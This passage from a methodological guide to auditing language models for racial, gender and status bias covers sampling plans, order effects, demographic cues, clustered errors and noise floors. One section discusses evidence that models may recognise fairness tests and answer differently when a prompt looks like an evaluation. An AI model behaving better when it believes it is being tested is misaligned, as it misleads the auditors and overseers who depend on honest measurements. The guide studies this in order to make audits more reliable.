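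Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half of the 0.090 gap in FairFund-Bench. In lending the gap was 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The *p*-value for the lending gap is about 0.3%, which would be significant in a study with one test but isn't in a family of 36 tests. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could take these figures as a small, consistent advantage, and that reading is at least as natural as "no effect".

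To learn what disparities the rankings could detect, the researchers added artificial ones of known size to the triage data and ran the usual analysis. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, both clearly above zero. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The analysis evidently works, but this check doesn't show that it can detect effects as small as the ones in dispute.

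The equivalence tests are stronger evidence. For hiring ratings, the margin was the published figure of 0.090 points, and the result passed narrowly, with the data limiting the gap to 0.084. For rankings, the planned sample was too small, so the researchers collected 3,000 more requests after seeing the first estimate. They disclosed this, and they set the margin at 0.067 positions before the extra data came in. The enlarged sample put the gap between Black and White applicants at 0.008 positions and limits it to 0.052, which is within the margin. However, the margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, while the test concerns Black applicants, for whom Lukk had found no ranking penalty. The data rule out a penalty for Asian job applicants less firmly.

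The results for lending and triage are inconclusive because the smallest ranking gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, roughly 2 and 3.5 times the published penalty.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their five models on Lukk's appeals. The effects had the same signs as the published ones, at −0.064 positions for Asian claimants and +0.193 positions for Black claimants, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may therefore be specific to the charity appeals. It may also depend on whether the instructions allow ties, because a model that must put equal candidates in some order may rank them by something irrelevant.

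### A gap that came from the sampling

In the same study, the researchers caught a mistake and reported it in full. They reworded the rating instruction and reran it on a subset of the hiring stimuli. Under one new wording, Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower than White applicants, so the paraphrase appeared to have created a bias.

The Black and White names had been paired with different résumés. The schedule for the subset assigned names to résumés in a regular cycle whose length shared a common factor with the number of résumés, so each name was paired with only some of them. Under the original wording, the résumés paired with Black names in this subset had averaged 2.96, and those paired with White names 3.39. When only shared résumés were compared, the effect of the new wording shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. A fresh sample with equal quotas gave +0.01.

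Any audit that samples only part of a matched design runs this risk. Counting which groups received which items, before anyone looks at the ratings, would reveal the problem.

### Order in the list

In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest group difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so order mattered about as much as any group effect, but not demonstrably more.

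In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found an order effect in the opposite direction. They made stronger and weaker versions of résumés by adding or removing qualifications, so they knew which of two candidates a model should prefer. All four models they tested chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last.

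Because the direction of the order effect differs between studies, an auditor can't subtract a standard correction for it, and balancing the order is safer. Roy and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and every list of four in all 24 orders, while the scheme in the table above balances positions with only four requests. The order of the answer options also needs balancing, since models can favour a particular option label whatever it stands for. The protocol in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) swaps the options for that reason.

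### Scores, decisions and forced guesses

A yes-or-no question can hide a difference that a score would show. For one software job, Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé. The average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model shortlisted both versions every time. If a different name had lowered the score by the same amount, an audit of shortlisting decisions would have found no gap.

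Questions that force a guess can mislead in the opposite direction, by revealing an association that has no effect on decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and others common. In one task, the models had to divide 100 probability points among levels of social status from a surname alone. Seven of the eight gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points. When the instructions allowed the models to answer that a surname wasn't enough information, four did so every time.

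The models then scored matched applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. For five of the eight models, the effect of an elite surname was within a preset margin of 0.10 standard deviations. The other three gave imprecise or borderline results. Models with stronger associations did not show reliably larger gaps in their decisions (the correlation was 0.20), though eight models are too few to settle whether the two are related. An auditor interested in hiring should therefore test hiring decisions and treat forced associations separately.

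### When a model recognizes the test

People who know they are in an experiment may behave better than usual, and a model may likewise answer differently when a request looks like a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran measured how often their models recognized one. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness or demographic bias. The other let the model answer in its own words. These are the shares of sets that the models called fairness tests:

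| Set of four applications | Choosing from a list | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from four races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, one racial group, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Applications of different quality, names from four races | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of different quality, one racial group | 74% | 5% |

The list evidently suggests the answer, since models given it "recognized" a fairness test in 74% of disguised sets that contained no racial contrast. The researchers treat the figures from the list as upper limits and those from the open answers as lower limits, which puts the recognition rate for a properly disguised audit between 2% and 70%.

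Other attempts to measure recognition have the same problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 20 fixed questions, 17 of which mention evaluation directly. The other three rely on indirect signs, because a model might react to the word itself. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines test-awareness scores that researchers derive by contrasting prompts. In every model family tested, the wording of those prompts determined whether larger models appeared more aware or less aware than smaller ones.

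A finding of no difference is harder to interpret when models may recognise the test. In the transparent sets, the five models ranked all four candidates equally every time. They also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, but never tied a disguised set. Equal ranks are a reasonable answer to otherwise identical applications, and the instructions allowed them, so the ties don't necessarily mean that the models recognised the test and hid a preference. Even if they hid nothing, the null result is almost useless because it doesn't show how they rank candidates who differ in other ways.

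This also weakens one argument in FairFund-Bench. Lukk found that models rarely split money equally when the stories differed in who was to blame, and inferred that equal splitting was specific to race and gender. But blame can be relevant to an appeal for help. A hobby is a fairer comparison because it isn't relevant to a job application, and the models tied in that case too. Lukk acknowledges that equal treatment may be the correct response.

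In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) give better evidence that test-like wording changes answers. They measured which pronouns six openly available models preferred for a person with a given physical trait, such as long hair. In one task the neutral prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind", and the test-like prompt replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". Across tasks, prompts that mentioned gender or gave explicit instructions produced more "they" and less "he". When they added mentions of gender to the prompts of two published bias benchmarks, the bias scores shifted significantly and in some cases changed direction.

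Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models detected the test. Bias tests are widely available online, and a model trained on them may have learned that such text usually continues neutrally. Under either explanation, the result may hold only for requests that look like tests. The reviewers of the Qistas items therefore had good reason to reject prompts that asked openly for balanced treatment.

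Explicit instructions to be fair don't affect all models the same way. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade texts that one model had written but that were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher grades to texts labelled with more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

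### Different cues for the same group

All the group comparisons in FairFund-Bench and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* rely on names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with three other cues, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, salary or legal advice. A prompt could include a note that the user's name was Tyrone, a note that the user was a Black man, or an earlier conversation with a user from the group. For the dialect cue, the researchers had the question rewritten in African American English. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

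For each prompt, researchers measured how much adding a racial cue shifted the answer, and then correlated these shifts. Black and White versions of the same cue shifted the answers in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.98. Different cues for the same race agreed much less, at 0.66. The answers therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled.

In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues pointed in clearly opposite directions on race, and the same was true of gender. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender, though the majority isn't necessarily right. These figures reflect only the direction of the gaps, not their size. The gaps for names and earlier conversations were mostly close to zero, and with around a million prompts per cue,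 even a trivial gap can be statistically clear.

Part of the explanation is that models often miss a cue. When asked to classify the user as Black, White or unknown, GPT-5.2 recognized explicit statements that the user was Black 99% of the time, names 9% to 36% of the time (depending on the list they came from), and earlier conversations less than 2% of the time. Gaebler and colleagues reported recognition rates over 90% for most of their comparisons, so an auditor can't assume that a cue that works in one set of prompts will work in another.

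Cues also carry other information. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it showed the largest gaps of any model when the dialect changed, so it must have reacted to something else in the rewritten text. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of mixture directly. In its main experiment, male and female versions of a résumé differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated average salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

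The researchers then crossed the two elements on 300 résumés, pairing some male names with "female" wording and some female names with "male" wording. The "male" wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. Without the crossed versions, the whole gap would have looked like an effect of the applicant's gender.

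Naming a group outright can reduce or increase the bias an audit measures. Lukk cites research in which models expressed positive attitudes to African Americans when the prompt named the group, but negative ones when only dialect signalled race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) instead reports more bias when the prompt named the person as a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of a Dutch urban youth language, naming the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds also increased the measured bias.

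### Realistic context

Most of these prompts contain little besides the application and an instruction. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested prompts more like an employer's. The first prompts contained résumés under different names, a yes-or-no question about an interview, and an instruction not to discriminate, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

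When the prompt included text from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants. The gap remained about as large after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

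The additions also interacted. When the three commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet then rejected almost everyone, which left too few acceptances to show a gap, so the researchers substituted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the written reasoning they checked mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

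These models are now well out of date, and the prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions. Even so, the experiment limits what *The Audit Decides the Verdict* can establish. That paper used minimal prompts, and most of its models answered without reasoning, so its null results don't cover a tool that supplies company information and requires a strict selection.

### What to put in the protocol

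An audit of one hiring tool should copy that tool's prompt, context and answer format. If the tool rates applicants one at a time, it doesn't much matter that ranking them would give a different result. An audit meant to support a claim about a model in general should test several formats and contexts. For the audit of Emily's and Lakisha's résumés, the plan might specify ratings, interview decisions and rankings, each with and without an employer's description. The rankings should mix résumés of different quality, since identical ones are likely to tie.

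The plan should also include several cues that people actually use, such as names, memberships and ways of writing. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking beforehand how strongly each cue signals the group and what else it changes in the text. They also recommend reporting results for each cue separately, with the range across cues, because a pooled average could hide opposite effects.

Testing all these variations reduces statistical power. Three formats, three cues and two levels of context make 18 combinations, and a Bonferroni correction would require a *p*-value below 0.28% for each. The plan should therefore name one combination as the primary test, ideally the one closest to real use, and use the others to check how far its result extends.

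The order of presentation should follow a written schedule in which each group appears equally often in each position and with each résumé. The auditor should verify those counts again for every subset. It also helps to plant a disparity of the smallest size that would matter. If the analysis can't recover it, the audit needs more data before a null result can count as evidence against a disparity of that size.

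## The sampling plan and the number of responses

An auditor who needs more data can add résumés, names, wordings of the instruction, or repeats of the same request. Repeats are the easiest to add, because the script only has to run longer, but they do the least to support a general conclusion.

### What each level of sampling supports

| Level | In the résumé audit | What a larger sample supports |
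|---|---|---|
| Items | 800 résumés | Conclusions about other résumés of the same kind |
| Names within a group | Lakisha Washington, Tamika Jefferson and others | Conclusions about Black women's names in general |
| Paraphrases | Several wordings of the rating instruction | Conclusions that don't depend on one wording |
| Repeats | The same request sent five times | A more exact average for that one request |

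An auditor who uses only one name per group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) therefore uses two names for each combination of race and sex in its main set of medical cases. With two names, an auditor can detect that a model treats names from the same group differently, but can only roughly estimate how much its treatment varies from name to name.

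An audit can collect many responses and still include too few universities or manuscripts to support general conclusions. For *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, which played the editor and reviewer of a scientific journal. The responses came from ten manuscripts, 40 author names and four universities, with 50 repeats of each combination for each of five prompts. As editor, the model gave papers from low-prestige universities quality scores about 1% lower. The high-prestige universities were Harvard and Stanford, and the low-prestige ones were Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. The researchers allowed for variation between names in their uncertainty estimates, but more repeats cannot show whether the penalty extends to other universities. They acknowledge that ten published papers from a single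 journal are a narrow basis for generalising.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured a limit of this kind on leaderboards for AI agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Their reliability score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means a ranking mostly reflects lasting differences. Rankings of complete agents scored 0.935 to 0.994, but rankings of the underlying models scored 0.148 to 0.841. The data covered few scaffolds, so even adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. A fairness auditor likewise needs to decide whether the conclusion is about one hiring tool or about the model inside it.

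### From the plan to a list of requests

A script turns the plan into a list with one row per request. For 800 résumés, two names and five repeats, the list has 8,000 rows. Each row identifies the résumé, the name, the wording and the repeat. The script applies the same settings to every request, including the model version, the temperature and the maximum response length.

The script should also randomize the order of the requests. Providers can change a hosted model without notice, so if every request about Emily went out on Monday and every request about Lakisha on Tuesday, an update on Monday night would look like an effect of the name. The safest order is to shuffle the résumés but send the two versions of each résumé one after the other, in random order.

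A mishap in the pain study shows why it helps to keep matched requests together. Young and Matthews ran some models on their own workstation. For the first 21 of 50 cases in one batch, another job was using the graphics cards, so most of one model ran on the slower main processor. A change of hardware can slightly alter a model's output, but the script reloaded the model only between cases. All versions of each case therefore ran on the same hardware, and the comparisons were still fair.

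Their study was not preregistered, but its script is a good template. It tied each hosted model to a single provider and blocked automatic switching to another. It numbered the repeats and used each repeat's number as its seed, which fixes the model's random draws, so that every patient identity got the same seeds. Two of the services did not support seeds. After a timeout, a dropped connection or a server error, the script retried up to three times, waiting longer each time. The plan for the résumé audit allows no retries after a refusal, because resending until the model answers would hide any gap in refusal rates.

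The script saved every response before trying to extract an answer from it. For the hosted models, it kept the exact request, the full reply, the time and any failed attempts. An interrupted run could therefore resume without repeating requests, and the researchers could correct a mistake in the scoring rule without collecting new responses.

Most of the hosted models received 3,120 requests each, which cost between 7 cents and $6.81 per model and setting. At those prices, an auditor can afford far more repeats than carefully checked test items.

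### Many items or many repeats

An audit might submit each résumé under two names to a model that scores résumés from 0 to 100. A response pair is one response under each name, and its gap is the difference between the two scores. The true gap may differ between résumés because the name matters more for some than for others, and the standard deviation of these true gaps is the between-item spread, s_b. The measured gap for a single résumé also varies from one repeat to the next, and its standard deviation across repeats is the within-item spread, s_w.

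Averaging *k* repeats of a résumé reduces the variance of its random noise to s_w²/*k*. Averaging over *n* résumés then divides both sources of variance by *n*:

variance of the mean gap = s_b²/*n* + s_w²/(*nk*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate tends to fall from the true gap. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, and the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. Here are three ways to spend 1,000 response pairs when s_b is 10 points and s_w is 20:

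| Design | s_b²/*n* | s_w²/(*nk*) | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 résumés, once each | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.71 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 résumés, ten times each | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.18 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 résumés, fifty times each | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.32 points | 6.5 points |

The noise from repeats is the same in all three designs, because it depends only on the total number of pairs. Their standard errors differ because they use different numbers of résumés. With 20 résumés, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.24 points.

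For a fixed total of *T* pairs, the variance is (*k*·s_b² + s_w²)/*T*, which is smallest when *k* = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic, assuming that new prompts are available and free. In practice, somebody has to write and check each résumé. If a new résumé costs *c* times as much as a response pair, the most efficient number of repeats is (s_w/s_b)·√*c*. With the spreads above and a résumé that costs as much as 25 pairs, the most efficient number is 2 × 5 = 10.

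Differences between names and between wordings also add to the variance. If the standard deviation of scores between names in the same group is 1 point, using two names per group adds 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the variance. This would raise the standard error of the best design in the table from 0.71 to 1.22 points, and adding more résumés could not bring it below 1. With 20 names per group, the standard error would be 0.77 points.

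Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula that covers items, wordings, judges and repeats, and uses a small pilot to find which to increase. In the pilot on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, most of the estimated variance came from the questions. A plan that sent every question three times had errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of the plan based on the pilot. Once all the questions had been used, adding new wordings reduced the error, roughly halving it at larger budgets compared with using one wording throughout.

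*Position* (2025) recommends at least three phrasings per question, so that the auditor can estimate how much phrasing matters, and then as many questions as the budget allows. It advises against sending each phrasing several times merely to reduce noise. But as researchers from Princeton University told NIST, an auditor needs repeats to tell whether a system always fails on the same items or fails unpredictably. For example, a model that refuses 10% of requests about Lakisha may always refuse the same 80 of 800 résumés, or it may refuse any résumé one time in ten. In the first case, the auditor could look for what those 80 have in common.

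Consistent answers can also justify a narrower confidence interval. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreement between the runs to bound the error. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 responses per model configuration, its average interval was narrower than that of uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

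These calculations assume that the plan fixed *n* and *k* in advance. An auditor who watches the results and stops early needs different formulas.

### How a large response count hides a small sample

An analyst who treats the 1,000 response pairs as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.71 points for every design in the table. For the design with 20 résumés and fifty repeats of each, that is less than a third of the correct figure. If the true average gap were zero, the analyst would report a significant difference about 55% of the time instead of 5%.

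The design effect measures how much the variance grows when responses come in clusters, such as repeats of the same résumé:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of responses (or response pairs) per cluster, and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In the example, ρ is 10²/(10² + 20²), or 0.2. With fifty repeats, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 pairs give about as much precision as 93 independent ones. Repeats would be as informative as new résumés if ρ were 0 and would add no information if it were 1.

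Different items can also form a cluster if they share a source. The 600 appeals in FairFund-Bench came from 75 stories, and the 168,000 responses in *What's in a Name?* came from 42 templates. Alseelawi and Aljumaily allow for this in the part of Qistas that compares pairs of texts. They expect two pairs per template with a correlation of 0.3, which gives a design effect of 1.3, so 100 pairs provide about as much information as 77 independent pairs.

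Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this arithmetic on maths problems generated from templates. When each sample had 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across samples was 2.7 points. When each sample had ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the problems were independent, contained the true score for 99% of the 100-template samples but only 51% of the ten-template samples.

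With ρ at 0.74, the textbook formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.77 times as large, but the measured ratio on held-out problems was 3.52. The samples from 100 templates had used up a large part of the available pool, which made them more alike than the formula assumes. After allowing for this, Qiu predicted 3.49. For software tasks grouped by project, ρ was only about 0.04, so the auditor needs a pilot or earlier results to know how much clustering matters.

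Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, such as several about the same passage. An alternative is the cluster bootstrap, available in the software library *evalci* (2026). This method draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. Whenever a résumé is drawn, all its repeats are included. But the method needs enough clusters. In Qiu's test with ten templates, its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time, better than 51% but short of 95%. With software tasks from a single project, the figure was zero, because one cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. Widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data raised the figure to between 93% and 98% for samples from few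 sources.

A small number of clusters can limit a significance test even when there are many responses, as the pain study shows. Each model configuration received 720 requests in the main set, but these covered only six cases, so a sign-flip test that treats the case as the unit has only six average gaps. Their signs can form 2⁶ = 64 patterns, and the two most extreme are all plus and all minus, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/64, or 3.1%. The study compared seven patient identities with the White male reference, and Holm's correction for seven comparisons requires the smallest *p*-value to be 0.7% or less, so no result from these cases could have passed. Young and Matthews recognised this and relied on another 50 cases for their main statistical conclusions.

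### Counting only the pairs that differ

Qistas compares refusals with the McNemar test, which reduces the effective sample further because it counts only pairs with different outcomes. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan 50 refusal pairs and assume that outcomes will differ in 30% of them, which leaves 15 informative pairs.

In 15 fair coin tosses, the two-sided probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 is 11.8%, and for 12 to 3 it is 3.5%. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the model refuses the same group in at least 12 of the 15 pairs. For an 80% chance of reaching 12, the true split must be about 84 to 16. That split corresponds to a gap in refusal rates of 0.30 × (84 − 16), or about 20 percentage points.

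The test would often miss smaller but still serious differences. If the true split were 75 to 25, with the model singling out one group three times as often as the other, the test would detect it only 46% of the time. The researchers calculate that reliable detection would take about 30 informative pairs, so the outcomes would have to differ in 60% of the 50 pairs. Their earlier plan had only 30 pairs, of which nine would have been informative, and could have detected only a split of about 91 to 9.

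Each run of this test would collect 300 responses per model, because Qistas sends each of the 100 requests three times. The repeats make each pair's outcome less random, but they don't add pairs. If refusals are rare, the test may have no power. With five informative pairs, for example, even a 5 to 0 split has a two-sided *p*-value of 6.25%.

### These items, or items like them

The formula for the mean gap assumes the résumés are a sample from a larger population. An auditor may instead want to know only how the model treats these particular résumés. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) makes this distinction for tests of ability. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions like them.

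The same distinction applies to a gap between groups. For a conclusion about the tested résumés alone, the between-item term drops out and the variance is s_w²/(*nk*). With 1,000 response pairs, the standard error is 0.63 points whether the audit uses 1,000 résumés or 20. For a conclusion about résumés in general, however, the standard error with 20 résumés is more than three times that of the best design.

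Keller and colleagues analyse their data with generalized linear mixed models. These are called "mixed" because they combine fixed effects, such as the effect of a name, with random effects, which treat the items as draws from a distribution. A simple version for interview decisions would be:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*·*x* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ·*x*

Here *p* is the probability of an interview, and *x* is 0 for Emily and 1 for Lakisha. The number *b* is the effect of the name on a typical résumé. The random effect *u*ᵢ measures the strength of résumé *i*, and *v*ᵢ measures how much its name effect differs from the typical one. The software estimates the spread of both, so a large spread in *v*ᵢ makes the auditor less certain about the name's effect on new résumés. An audit with many names would also need a random effect for the name.

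The researchers tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed models and simple averages give similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models give narrower intervals. This extra precision depends on more assumptions, some of which the auditor can check against the data. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population of questions.

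The models can also be used to find where the variation lies. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question varied less between attempts on the table task than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more between questions. Extra repeats would therefore be worth less for the table task, and extra questions would be worth more.

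Statistical modeling cannot make a conveniently chosen set of items representative. The ten manuscripts in *Prestige over merit* had all passed peer review, so the language model seldom rejected them. Howell and colleagues point out that an author's status might matter more for borderline papers.

### Programming interfaces and real accounts

Most audits send requests through the developer's programming interface (API), which lets a script choose the model version and settings and start each request without any conversation history. A chatbot's website or app gives the model additional instructions, tools and often a memory of earlier conversations.

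Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, sent GPT-5.3 Instant the same questions three times through the API and three times through the ChatGPT website, without logging in. The questions included 198 from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. With web search off, answers to the same BBQ question disagreed 8.9% of the time between two API runs, 10% between two website runs, and 13% between an API run and a website run. Across all the questions and search settings, the higher disagreement between API and website was statistically significant, so the choice between them added variation beyond that between repeats.

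*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project, sampled responses from real accounts. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five US states installed a browser extension that asked political questions from their own accounts. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two judge models, which were not shown the memory setting, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

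Two answers under the same setting also differ, so the researchers used the repeats to measure this noise floor. The difference in slant between answers with and without memory exceeded that floor by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The researchers describe the analysis as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

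In this design, users take the place of résumés. Asking each of the 160 participants more questions would make the average for this group more precise, but a firmer conclusion about other people would require more participants. The participants had also agreed to install the extension, so they may differ from people who would refuse.

Real accounts give the auditor less control than the API does. A user's history can reveal age, occupation and interests along with political views, so it can't serve as a matched cue. Even with memory off, the model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location, so the conditions differ from the API's. For a screening tool that uses the API, an API audit with the tool's own prompt and settings is the better test. To learn how a consumer chatbot treats its users, an auditor needs to sample accounts as well.

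## Telling a group difference from the model's own variation

The study of real ChatGPT accounts could estimate the effect of memory only because it measured how much two answers differ when the setting stays the same. Audits with matched pairs need the same measurement, because the decision can change when a request is repeated under the same name.

### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, an auditor sends the same request several times and calculates the share of response pairs that disagree. If seven of ten responses to a résumé recommend an interview and three don't, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the floor for that résumé is 47%. The floor for the audit is the average over all résumés.

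*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in an agent that handles simulated patients. The agent sets the urgency, orders tests, decides on admission, prescribes and arranges follow-up, with a separate model call for each step. The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything and recorded six yes-or-no actions per run. They then compared each action across every pair of runs of the same case, which gave 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, the action differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

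The floor varied between actions, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled substance. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so some of the 17.9% may reflect a vague question. The floor also varied between cases. All ten responses agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action.

Across six models from five developers, the floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. These were the two smallest models of known size, so size did not predict the floor. A flip rate of 15% would be six times the floor for Qwen3 4B but well below it for Phi-3 Mini.

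The floor also depends on the settings. At temperature zero, three of four models running on the researchers' own machine always repeated their actions, but the actions of a model on a commercial service still differed in 2.3% of pairs. Taking the majority of five responses cut the main model's floor by 39%. However, a majority vote changes how the decision is made, so an auditor should use it only if the deployed tool does.

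### What a flip rate can show

A small pilot by the same team shows how easily a model's own variation can be mistaken for bias. The pilot tested six actions for each of four cases. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid flipped 6 of the 24 actions, while resending the original description unchanged flipped 5. The researchers then found that they had reworded one of the reference prompts after the model declined it, so even this comparison was flawed, and they drew no conclusion about bias.

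A flip rate no higher than the floor doesn't show that a model is fair, either. For a yes-or-no decision with one response per name, Bellibatlu and colleagues derive this relation for each case:

expected flip rate = average of the two names' floors + (difference in probability)²

Suppose the model recommends an interview 50% of the time for Emily and 60% of the time for Lakisha, for every one of 800 résumés. The floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the squared difference adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the expected flip rate is 50%. The ten-point gap in interview rates raises the flip rate by only one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance with 800 pairs.

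The direction of the flips is much more informative. Of about 400 flips, roughly 240 would favour Lakisha and 160 would favour Emily. Fair coin tosses would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. McNemar's test makes this comparison.

The floor has to be measured for both names. If the probabilities are 50% for Emily and 90% for Lakisha, the expected flip rate is 50%, equal to Emily's floor, even though the probabilities differ by 40 percentage points. The researchers recommend repeating the requests for both groups in random order, reporting the floor and flip rate separately for each action, and testing the direction with a paired test.

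### Edits that should make no difference

Repeating an identical prompt measures only the randomness in the model's responses. A model may also change its answer after any edit, even one unrelated to a person's group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they reworded one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time.

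The researchers recommend comparing each group edit with a rewording of about the same size, because larger rewordings cause more flips. For one question about whether patients could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed text grew from 5% to 60%. They also reanalysed an earlier medical audit that had edited gender and writing style. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had a larger effect than identical repeats, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than that of rewording.

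This standard can be too demanding. A rewording may accidentally change the meaning, which raises the baseline. More importantly, a cue that always pushes scores down can do harm even if rewordings move individual scores just as far in both directions. Yang and colleagues found this pattern when Qwen3-32B classified biographies as belonging to professors or nurses. Swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, but a test of direction clearly showed that female versions moved the model towards "nurse".

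An individual name can also create what looks like a group difference. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, Gemma 3 12B rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men when only names signalled identity. Most of the difference came from one of the two White men's names. The other groups averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh. The researchers did not test this pattern formally, but if Greg Baker had been the only White man's name they used, they might have reported the effect of one name as a group difference.

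### Six groups against two runs

Even a carefully measured floor is misleading if it measures a different quantity from the audit. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibaltu and colleagues (2026) describe making this mistake themselves. Their benchmark has models assess invented job candidates, loan applicants and emergency patients. The model sees each profile under six names, one each for White, Black and Hispanic men and women, and returns a decision and a score.

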